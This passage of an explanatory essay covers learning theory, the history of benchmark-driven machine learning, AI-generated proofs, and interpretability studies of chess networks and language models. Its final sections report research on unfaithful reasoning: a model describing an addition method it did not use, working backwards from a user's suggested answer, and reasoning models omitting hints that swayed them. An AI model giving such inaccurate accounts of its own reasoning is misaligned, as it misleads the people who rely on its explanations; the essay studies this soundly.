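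The result has limits. Cagnetta and colleagues had to use trained networks to estimate γ, though networks of different designs gave similar values. Their networks could use only a few dozen earlier words, while commercial models train on trillions of words and can take in more than 100,000 at once. The theory also covers only the effect of adding text, not of adding weights or computation.

### The sceptics

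*Quick paper review*, LawrenceC's response to Simon and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained results that people already knew. The main practical success is the rules for choosing a learning rate, which engineers could have found by experiment or with much simpler mathematics. LawrenceC may have softened this view within days, judging by the title of a follow-up, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*.

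Simon and colleagues answer that major sciences usually took decades to develop, and that deep learning's successes, which supply most of the evidence, are recent. This fairly answers the complaint about slow progress, but it does not show that the theory will become useful. In *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a researcher who works in the area and likes the programme admits to having no answer yet to why networks generalise, and to having found no satisfying theory of data. Such a theory would have to explain what makes real photographs and texts learnable when random labels are not.

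LawrenceC's more serious objection is that learning mechanics offers no hope of finding the algorithm inside any particular network. Simon and colleagues do not claim that it can. They compare their theory to physics and leave that work to interpretability research, which they compare to biology. With such a theory, Pomerleau could have predicted his network's loss to three decimal places and still not known that it was following the grass.

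## Why did the research field reward performance more than explanation?

A network that follows the grass and one that follows the road get the same score wherever roads have grass beside them. Careers in machine learning depended on such scores. In 2018 Csaba Szepesvári of DeepMind said that a paper was more likely to be published if it beat a benchmark than if it explained how the software worked, according to a *Science* report quoted by MindBlog (2018).

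In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, the sociologists Koch and Peterson (2024) trace this preference to the way the US government paid for research in the 1980s. They interviewed 45 people and counted papers on different methods in a collection of 90,000. They divide the field's history into three periods: open-ended exploration until 1987, benchmarking under pressure from government funders until 2011, and deep learning, largely paid for by big companies, from 2012 to 2021.

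### Research without a score

The main American funder in the first period was the Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its early computing programme, believed in funding people rather than projects. In 1963 the agency gave MIT $2.2 million, much of which went to Marvin Minsky's group. Minsky and his former colleague John McCarthy disagreed about what intelligence was, and neither had a test that could prove the other wrong. Researchers mostly demonstrated their programs on toy problems, such as stacking simulated blocks, and methods that worked on these problems rarely worked on harder tasks.

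Some DARPA managers lacked the expertise to judge the work. According to a history that Koch and Peterson quote, they relied on clues such as a speaker's nervousness and the reactions of other grant-holders in the room.

By the early 1980s companies were investing heavily in expert systems, which applied if-then rules taken from human specialists. One medical system diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because it had no rule against doing so. Engineers could find and fix such faults because they could read every rule. This also made the programs much easier to explain than neural networks, but researchers had no reliable way to tell which programs worked best. Investment and grants collapsed in the late 1980s.

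### The speech contests of 1987 and 1988

In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a contest. Teams would transcribe recordings they had not heard before, the most accurate program would win the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods. The usual score for such a task is

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words spoken

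If someone says "show all ships in the gulf" and the program writes "show tall ships in gulf", one word is wrong and one is missing. The error rate is 2/6, or 33%.

Two programs took part in the first contest, in 1987. One, from Carnegie Mellon, used hand-written rules. The other, from the company BBN, used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of unseen states, roughly the sounds of each word. Each state produces the measured signal with a certain probability, which the program estimates from recordings. The program then looks for the words that maximise

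P(words) × P(signal, given those words)

Suppose the word after "recognise" sounds a little more like "peach" than "speech". The signal has a probability of 0.3 if the word is "peach" and 0.2 if it is "speech". But in the training text, "speech" follows "recognise" once in 100 times and "peach" once in 100,000. Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.002 for "speech" and 0.000003 for "peach", so the program writes "speech" without anyone having written a rule for unclear sounds.

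The statistical program won narrowly in 1987. The next year five more teams joined, and it beat the rule-based program easily. John Makhoul, who helped build the statistical program, told Koch and Peterson that linguists had dismissed such methods as "dumb engineering". IBM had used them for speech in the 1970s, but the contest gave them a public test that critics could not easily dispute.

The same arrangement could settle other disputes quickly. Shared data prevented teams from winning by choosing easier examples, and a hidden test exposed programs that had only memorised. Funders could rank teams by a single score without following the technical argument. The score was crude, because mistaking "gulf" for "golf" counted the same as mistaking "the" for "a". Still, two contests did more to settle the dispute than years of debate about language. Benchmarks spread to computer vision and other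 fields, and a record score gradually became almost a requirement for publication at the leading conferences.

### Why nobody could score an explanation

Suppose two teams explain why a network flags certain mammograms. One team highlights the patch of each image that most affected the network's output. The other offers a short rule that agrees with the network on 95% of mammograms. A radiologist may find the patches more useful, while the rule is better at predicting what the network will do. Judges of a contest between the two teams would first have to decide what an explanation is for.

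*There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in general terms. Whether a photograph contains a bird is a fact about the world, but people have to agree on what makes a system interpretable. Researchers can still measure interpretability, for example by testing whether an explanation correctly predicts the effect of changing part of a network, but there are many such tests and no single ranking that everyone accepts.

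Other standards survived for a while. Pat Langley, the first editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, asked for theoretical and psychological evaluation as well as experiments. Papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods that learned from little data got credit. Koch and Peterson found that tables that reported only accuracy had largely replaced these plots.

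### Three defences of prediction

The statistician Leo Breiman defended the emphasis on accuracy in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). Most statisticians, he wrote, assumed that a fairly simple formula had produced their data, and then interpreted its constants. A small minority assumed nature's mechanism was unknown and looked for any program that predicted well. Breiman argued that if a formula predicts badly, its constants describe the formula rather than nature. On records of 155 hepatitis patients, a standard formula predicted who would survive with an error rate of 17.4%. His random forest, a vote among many decision trees, had an error rate of 12.3%, and different measurements were important in its predictions.

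Another statistician, Bradley Efron, replied that the paper looked like an argument for "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle". Breiman did want to learn about nature, and he probed his forest to do so. But he observed that many different programs can predict equally well while relying on different measurements. Accuracy cannot then show which program, if any, relies on the real cause.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, went further in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that building researchers' own knowledge into programs is satisfying and helps at first, but that general methods of search and learning overtake those programs as computation becomes cheaper. His examples were chess, Go, speech and vision. He concluded that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex" and that researchers should build methods that can discover those contents. If he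 is right, trying to understand a task well enough to write down its rules is usually a poor way to build a program. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that people had designed convolutional networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture, so human knowledge had moved into the design rather than disappeared.

Moritz Hardt, who studies benchmarks at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts most of the criticisms of benchmarks but asks why they worked at all. Statisticians advised keeping test data locked away, but machine-learning researchers put it on the internet and reused it repeatedly. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

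The statisticians had good reason to worry. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and a contestant who knows nothing submits 1,000 sets of random answers. Each set scores about 50%. She reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then answers each question by a majority vote of all the sets. Her combined answers will score about 60% on this test, although she has learned nothing that would help her with new questions.

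In practice researchers mostly avoided this trap. Methods that did well on CIFAR-10 also tended to do well on ImageNet. When researchers trained the main designs of the ImageNet era on ImageNot, a deliberately different collection of the same size, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, but their scores did not carry over. Benchmarks were therefore useful for choosing between networks but a poor way to predict how well a network would do elsewhere. A claim that a network is superhuman depends on its score holding up.

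### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of Berkeley received a prize at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a paper they had written ten years earlier. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy because its methods worked but people did not know why. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Rahimi and Recht (2017) explained that they mainly wanted better experiments, not more theorems, and complained that experimental work had come to mean "beating benchmarks". According to MindBlog, Rahimi also recommended removing parts of a system one at a time. AlphaGo's designers had done this.

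One of Rahimi and Recht's examples was batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's sums so that they have a standard average and spread across a batch of examples. It made networks train faster, and its inventors said in 2015 that it did so by keeping the inputs to each layer stable. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT added noise that made those inputs unstable again, and the network still trained faster than one without batch normalisation. Engineers had relied on the method for three years before this fairly simple experiment cast doubt on the explanation.

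A weaker example in the speech was a network whose training was ruined by a small change in how some software rounded numbers. Rahimi and Recht presented this as a sign that gradient descent is fragile. A colleague then found that the change had rounded a setting from 0.999 to 1, which made the program divide by zero. Rahimi and Recht acknowledged that this was an ordinary software bug.

Yann LeCun, who then led Facebook's AI research, called the comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that inventions almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He added that researchers had once abandoned neural networks for over ten years because the networks lacked mathematical guarantees. He also called understanding a good thing and said the field needed more of it,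 so Koch and Peterson misrepresent him when they write that he questioned the usefulness of theory altogether.

In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods were important and said the real problem was teaching. Newcomers saw whole systems that worked and could not tell which parts mattered. By then, he and LeCun disagreed more about the word "alchemy" than about what to do.

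Many researchers distrusted neural networks during the lost decade because they feared that training would get stuck, as LeCun says, but that is only part of the explanation. Support vector machines also had better scores, including on the standard digit test in 2002, and Lotfi and colleagues blame benchmarks for the lost decade. Researchers who cared about scores therefore favored support vector machines over networks, as did those who cared about guarantees.

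### Was the steam engine a good comparison?

The dates support LeCun. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, and James Watt improved the design in 1765. Sadi Carnot did not publish his theory of such engines until 1824. In modern terms, it sets a limit:

greatest possible efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold part / temperature of the hot part)

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 373 kelvin (100°C) and a condenser at 313 kelvin (40°C), the limit is 16%. Watt could not have calculated this.

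Watt did, however, know why Newcomen's engine wasted fuel. He measured the steam that a small model used and found that each stroke took several times the cylinder's volume. Most of the steam was reheating the cylinder, which cold water had just cooled. Watt therefore condensed the steam in a separate vessel so the cylinder could stay hot. This is close to the kind of experiment that Rahimi and Recht asked for.

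Watt could also say what each part of his engine did, though he lacked a general law. Designers of neural networks are almost in the opposite position, because they can use scaling laws to predict a large network's loss but cannot say what most of its units do. The steam engine shows that a technology can succeed before its theory exists, but it is a poor example of success without explanation.

Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) suggests a comparison with cryptography before modern theory instead. People long considered the Vigenère cipher unbreakable, until Charles Babbage and Friedrich Kasiski worked out how to break it in the nineteenth century. A pump's daily record is good evidence that it will work tomorrow, but a cipher with the same record can still fail once an opponent finds its weakness. The cipher is the better comparison for a network that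 faces opponents, as in Go.

### Did data and computing matter more than ideas?

Koch and Peterson argue that deep learning took over "not because of any major intellectual advancement" but because it could make the most of large datasets and faster computers. They found that papers on neural networks increased sharply in 2013 while papers on competing methods stayed level. Power also moved to companies. In 2022 Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion on AI research, while the US government spent just over $6 billion. Making a network bigger was a safer investment than looking for a new idea, and a scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation was "the path of least resistance".

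This explains 2012 fairly well, because AlexNet's basic design was old, but it explains the following years less well. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues introduced skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that the layer only has to learn a correction. They compared networks with and without these connections on the same ImageNet photographs. The table shows how often each network's first guess was wrong.

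| Layers | Without skip connections | With skip connections |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| 34 | 28.5% | 25.0% |

Adding layers made the ordinary network slightly worse but clearly improved the one with skip connections. The two 34-layer networks had the same number of weights and needed almost the same computation, so the improvement came from the skip connections.

Other evidence suggests that better methods contributed to progress, along with larger networks. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI estimated in 2020 that better methods had cut the computation needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44 in seven years. Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit reader, using a similar set of digits because the original was lost. Modern training methods reduced its errors by about 60% without any extra data, though he also trained it for longer. Koch and Peterson quote his remark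 from the same exercise that little had changed since 1989 except the size of networks, but they themselves credit two later ideas, the transformer and training on unlabelled text.

Data and computing therefore explain the timing of deep learning's success better than its extent. But the field did not require researchers to explain why their new ideas worked either. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, reported that several small changes to its design improved its scores. He offered no explanation and attributed the success to "divine benevolence".

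*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of Koch and Peterson's study, describes how the habit reinforced itself. Benchmarks favoured large networks, which were the most accurate. These networks were so opaque that reviewers struggled to judge them any other way, which made benchmarks even more important. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that scaling made explanation less necessary. A company could be fairly confident that more data and computation would improve a network, while a search for explanations might produce nothing.

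### Benchmarks under strain

Hardt thinks language models have weakened the conditions under which benchmarks worked. They learn from so much of the internet that outsiders often cannot tell whether a model has already seen material like the test. He suggests training every model on the same practice material before comparing them, so that none is better prepared.

In rankings that combine many tasks, adding other models can also reverse the order of two models. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses to B on a third, so A has the better average rank. Now add two weak models that come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's ranks are now 1, 1 and 4, and B's are 2, 2 and 1, so B has the better average, although neither A nor B has changed.

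Lotfi and colleagues are more worried about research that never gets a score. Backpropagation began partly as Linnainmaa's method for tracking rounding errors, and no AI contest would have rewarded it in 1970. They propose that conferences use several ranking systems side by side, so that a paper could be accepted for a new idea without beating a record. They also suggest choosing partly at random among papers of similar quality.

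Lotfi and colleagues concede that their examples all succeeded in the end, so they cannot show how many good ideas were abandoned because of benchmarks. They compare their case to protecting species without knowing which ones will prove essential. This is a reasonable argument for some variety of ideas, but it doesn't establish how much a field should give up to preserve it.

### Proofs that nobody understood

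Theoretical computer science seemed safe from this problem because it judged work by proof, and someone who proved a hard theorem could normally explain the proof. In 2026 AI separated proving a theorem from being able to explain it. On October 6 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even good approximate answers to many optimisation problems are hard to compute. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. The proof-checking program Lean had certified the Unique Games proof, but Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI's help.

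Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain problems. Russell Impagliazzo, who had helped propose the hypothesis, was helping to organise an independent review of the announcements. He said in an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* that a human who solves a problem also shares the thought process, which is often worth more than the solution.

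AI had also made it easier for people to submit papers they did not understand. In August 2026, Feige observed in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that work done almost entirely by AI was increasingly reaching the quality of major conferences. The programme committee of STOC, one of those conferences, adopted experimental rules for 2027. Each author may appear on at most five submissions, which must be public and carry the authors' names. Reviewers may use AI if the authors agree. Authors must disclose any substantial use of AI and submit a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work and what is new in it, although they could read out a script that AI had written.

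*How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) describes a stricter hiring proposal from a group of theory faculty. Departments would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and examine how well the candidate understands them, for instance in a blackboard talk. Candidates would find it much harder to fake answers to live questions, but a conference could hardly question everyone who submits a paper.

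## What have researchers found inside superhuman networks?

AlphaZero learned chess from self-play alone, so nothing in its training required it to represent the game as people do. Researchers can use familiar ideas such as king safety to explain its moves if those ideas appear inside the network anyway. Otherwise, they first have to work out how to describe what the network represents instead. Interpretability researchers rely on recording each unit's output, called its activation, and on changing activations while the network runs. They can do both for every unit in a trained network, but not for every neuron in a human expert's brain.

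### Reading a concept with a probe

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched the network for human chess concepts. They used linear probes, which are weighted sums of a layer's activations z:

prediction = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

To build a probe, the researchers pick a concept that a short program can calculate, such as how many pawns a side is ahead. They calculate it for up to 100,000 positions from human games, run the same positions through AlphaZero and record the 16,384 activations after one layer. They then choose the probe's weights so that its predictions match the concept as closely as possible, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. AlphaZero's own weights stay fixed. The researchers then test the probe on new positions.

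For concepts with a range of values, the score is

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

Suppose the true values in four positions are 3, 1, −1 and −3, and the probe predicts 2, 2, −2 and −2. Each squared error is 1, so they add up to 4. The squared distances of the true values from their average, 0, add up to 20, so r² is 1 − 4/20, or 0.8. A probe that always predicted the average would score 0.

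A weighted sum of 16,384 inputs can fit many patterns by itself, so McGrath and colleagues also fitted probes to random numbers and to the raw description of the board. If a probe works much better on layer 10 than on the raw board, the layers in between have made the concept easier to read.

Many concepts passed this test. Once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 of its million steps, researchers could predict Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation from layer 10 with an r² above 0.75. Many concepts began to appear at around 32,000 steps, when the program's opening play was also changing quickly, and a second training run gave similar results. Early in training, AlphaZero's estimates of who was winning mainly followed the count of pieces. King safety and piece mobility became important later.

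One probe predicted whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move, and its accuracy rose from layer to layer. Recognising such a threat requires working out a possible reply, which the network evidently does without tree search.

Probes for several features of pawn structure did poorly, and a few scored close to zero. The network may still represent these features, because the penalty on the probes' weights favours concepts stored in a few units and can miss information spread over many. The probe for Stockfish's evaluation was also imperfect, but some of its errors made sense. In all 12 of the extreme cases where it rated White too highly, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for such captures because its search plays them out first, whereas AlphaZero's activations apparently reflected the coming capture.

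### Why a readable concept may go unused

A successful probe shows that information is present in a layer, but not that later layers use it. Suppose two units in a toy network carry a mixture of king safety, s, and the number of bishops, c:

h₁ = s + c and h₂ = s − c

The next layer adds h₁ and h₂, so its output is 2s. A probe with weights 0.5 and −0.5 recovers c with an r² of 1, but c has no effect on the output, because adding a bishop raises h₁ by 1 and lowers h₂ by 1.

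McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes only measure correlation. To show that a network uses a concept, researchers have to change the activations and see whether its choice of move changes.

### Looking for concepts that people lack

Probes can find only the concepts that researchers think to look for. Schut and colleagues tried to extract new ones from AlphaZero, using the record of its search. For a given position, they compared the line of play that the search selected with lines it rejected. They then looked for a vector of weights, one per unit, that made the weighted sum of activations higher throughout the selected line than in the rejected ones.

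Suppose a layer has two units. The first two positions of the preferred line have activations (2, 1) and (3, 1), and those of a rejected line have (1, 1) and (1, 2). The vector (1, 0) qualifies because it gives the preferred positions 2 and 3 and the rejected ones 1 and 1. The vector (0, 1) fails at the second position, where it gives the preferred line 1 and the rejected line 2. Many vectors may qualify, so the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest total absolute value, which keeps the concept to a few units.

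Most vectors found this way are of little use, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the rest. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter tested for novelty by checking whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the vector better than patterns from human games. It removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2% of the original set.

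Four leading grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's answers to them and then solved a new set based on the same concepts. The percentages in the table are the published results, which don't name the players. The counts are calculated from the number of puzzles each player saw.

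| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large rise if both sets of puzzles were equally hard, but nobody established that they were. The study had no control group of players who solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's answers, so some of the gain may come from easier puzzles or from practice with the format. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so players could also improve by learning the kinds of moves AlphaZero tends to play without learning the concept. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025),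 the published version of the study, calls the human study preliminary.

It is also uncertain how new the concepts are. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to e3. Schut and colleagues accept that provoking a pawn move is an old idea. They consider a queen sacrifice several moves later potentially new, and it works only because the pawn has moved.

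### Activation patching and learned look-ahead

Activation patching tests whether a network uses a piece of information. Researchers run the network on a normal position, then on a copy with one small change, such as an extra pawn. They then run the normal position again, replacing one activation or a small group with the values from the altered copy. If the output changes a lot, the replaced activations carried information that the network uses. In the toy network, replacing h₁ and h₂ with their values from a position with an extra bishop would leave the output unchanged, showing that the network ignores bishops.

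*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses patching to study Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer-built recreation of AlphaZero. The paper examines the policy network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, without its usual tree search. The network keeps a separate group of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test which squares matter.

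The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network they were studying solved but a weaker one did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the first move by looking ahead, its activations for h4 should affect that choice, even though no piece moves there on the first move.

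The researchers measured the effect in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct first move. Patching the square of the third move (White's second) in layer 10 lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the square that differed between the two boards, lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

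Two further experiments supported this conclusion. One attention head often passed information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Each head has 4,096 numbers, each controlling how much information passes between one pair of squares. Setting only the number for this pair to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the third move from the activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

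This is strong evidence of look-ahead, because probing and intervention identify the same squares. But the puzzles were chosen to require calculation, so the result doesn't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues also followed only a single line of play and could not write down the algorithm. Diogo Cruz extended the work in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025) and found that the network contains information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Cruz also found evidence that it considers several lines, and the results differed greatly from position to position.

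### Winning moves that the last layers discard

Look-ahead found in a network may not decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, since revised), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek examined the same Leela network with a method called the logit lens. The network's final step turns the last layer's activations into move probabilities. The researchers applied that step to the earlier layers too, which shows the move the network would play if it stopped there.

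In a tournament between these versions, playing strength rose from an Elo rating of 351 for the raw input to 1082 after layer 10 (the layers are numbered 0 to 14), 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the whole network. Yet in many puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the full network chose a different one. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 similar ones that the network solved.

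They repeated Jenner and colleagues' three experiments on the forgotten puzzles and again found look-ahead, though the effects were somewhat smaller. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the winning move still ranked first after the last attention step, so only the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, could have displaced it.

About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. In 97% of cases, the part of Leela that estimates who is winning rated the position after the correct move higher, which conflicted with the network's choice of move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers are biased towards safe moves, which is sensible in most games but wrong when a sacrifice wins.

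They tested this by steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations of one layer:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction

This direction makes the network give more priority to reducing the opponent's threats. Adding it to layer 13 with a negative strength has the opposite effect, and doing so recovered the winning move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change recovered 62.4% of the forgotten ones. In total, the network solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 it had solved before. Random directions helped much less, so caution is very probably part of the cause, but 71.7% may overstate its share. Steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, which had no forgotten answer to recover. Chess puzzles often reward sacrifices, so a general push towards aggressive play would raise the score even without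 removing a specific obstacle.

Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether Leela's training caused the forgetting. They ran the search that supplies the policy network's training targets, and it gave the winning move an average of 93.1% of its visits in the forgotten puzzles. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the network toward the right answer. The complete program, which combines the network with tree search, also finds most of the forgotten moves if it has enough time. The network alone is a strong player, but the claim that Leela is superhuman depends on the network and search together.

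### Tracing one whole decision

Patching shows that a square or an attention head matters, but not what its activations mean. Single units don't have clear labels either, as the earlier example of the bridge, tunnel and level crossing showed. A sparse dictionary would describe the activities of those two units with three features, one per concept, so (−0.5, 0.87) would become "tunnel" alone.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, built such a dictionary for every layer of a newer Leela network. They trained replacement parts that take the same input as the originals and imitate their output, but use only 30 of 16,384 possible features on each square. Three chess players rated from 1 to 5 how consistently each feature responded to the same thing. Features of the two main types averaged 4.15 and 3.73, while ordinary units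 averaged 2.05.

The most detailed case is a rare blunder. The network solves 99.6% of puzzles with checkmate in one move, but in this position it gave the mating move, queen takes pawn on h7, a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues changed individual features to find out why.

| Change inside the network | Probability of the mating move |
|---|---|
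| None | 28.8% |
| Block the signal that White's bishop on d3 covers h7 | 23.4% |
| Insert a signal that Black's rook defends h7 | 9.3% |
| Delete the signal that White has a pawn on g2 | 90.6% |

The first two changes make sense in chess terms, because the queen needs the bishop's support and the mate would fail if the rook defended h7. The last change exposes the fault, because the pawn on g2 has nothing to do with the mate, yet its presence made the network rate the safer move higher. Removing the real pawn from the board had almost the same effect, raising the probability to 91.7%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gives too much weight to defence, much as Sandmann and colleagues found with a different method and an older Leela network.

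This is close to what an engineer could do with Deep Blue, except that the researchers had to name the features afterwards, and some still have no name. For several tactical features, the human-written description was correct about 65–75% of the time when the feature was active.

### Shuffled pieces and adjustable skill

A probe that seems to detect "control of the centre" may only be detecting the kinds of positions where it usually occurs. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with Chess960, a variant in which the back-row pieces start in a random order. Experts labelled 240 positions for six concepts. The researchers used DeepMind's 270-million-weight network, which was built to play without search. They trained probes on normal chess and tested them on the shuffled positions.

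Lomasov and colleagues found that their probes were less accurate on shuffled positions than on normal ones. The paper's summary gives the fall as 10–20%, but its results show falls of 1 to 12 percentage points, with an average of about 8. For example, one kind of probe recognised a strong knight outpost in 84% of normal positions and 72% of shuffled ones. The researchers conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns, which fits its weaker play in Chess960. But the probes were trained only on normal positions, so they may account for part of the fall. The individual figures are also rough, because there were only 40 shuffled positions per concept.

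Accuracy also fell with depth, from 80–85% for the clearest concepts in early layers to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. The paper describes the late layers as "alien". A simpler explanation is that early layers represent the board and late layers select a move, so the board information no longer has to be kept in the same form. McGrath and colleagues found something similar in AlphaZero, where threats and the balance of pieces were easiest to read in earlier layers and became harder to read in later ones.

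A computation can also move to different layers without any change in the weights. Maia-3, which imitates human players and takes a skill rating as an input, is not superhuman, but it allows an experiment that Leela does not. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) removed each of Maia-3's 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much the score of a move changed. He then calculated the average layer of the heads, weighting each head by its effect.

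For moves that attack the king and queen at once, raising the skill input from 700 to 2500 moved this average 0.52 to 0.88 layers deeper in the eight-layer network. The average also moved deeper for blunders, which the network became less likely to play, so growing confidence in a move can't explain the shift. A description of where a network does its processing at one setting may therefore be wrong at another.

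### A traced diagnosis

In 2018, Been Kim, later a co-author of both AlphaZero studies, helped develop a related method and apply it to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy. The researchers found a direction in the network's activations for each sign of the disease, then measured how often a small step in that direction raised the network's score for a given grade. For the most severe grade, the network responded to the signs that doctors use. For mild disease, it also responded to aneurysms that doctors associate with a higher grade, which helps explain why it often graded mild cases as moderate.

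In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, reached a diagnosis. They described a woman 30 weeks pregnant, with pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. The model's answer was disturbed vision.

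That answer makes sense if the model had identified pre-eclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy, as a possible diagnosis, but neither the prompt nor the answer so far had named it. The researchers used an attribution graph, in which each node is a feature and each arrow shows how much one feature contributed to another. Features for the pregnancy and the symptoms fed into features for pre-eclampsia, which fed into features for its other signs, such as disturbed vision and protein in the urine. Features for gallbladder disease were also active, but more weakly.

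*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* treats such graphs as hypotheses to test by intervention. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, a sign of gallbladder disease. The model had therefore used an intermediate diagnosis that it never wrote down. This one case in one small model doesn't show that the model usually reaches its diagnoses this way.

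### Do written reasons match the computation?

Language models can also write out their reasons, which would be a much easier way to explain their answers if the reasons were faithful, meaning that they described what actually produced the answer. Researchers can check this directly with attribution graphs. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had learned to add and to describe addition from different parts of its training, which did not require the description to match the method it used.

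In another test, the researchers asked for 5 times the cosine of 23423, rounded down, and added that someone had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives exactly 4. The cosine is about 0.76 if the number is in radians and 0.92 if in degrees. The graph showed that the model had obtained 0.8 by working backwards from the suggested answer. On an easier problem with a square root, the model's written steps matched its computation.

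In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' stated reasoning omits something that influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one of the options. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so a faithful account of its reasoning should mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

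Those models are well over a year old, and the percentages may not hold for current ones. The hints were also short, and a model could use them without writing anything down. When a model can only do a long calculation by writing it out, the written reasoning is more likely to show how it reached the answer. Even so, a doctor can't assume that a model's stated reasons for a diagnosis include everything that influenced it.

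### How much of the behaviour is explained?

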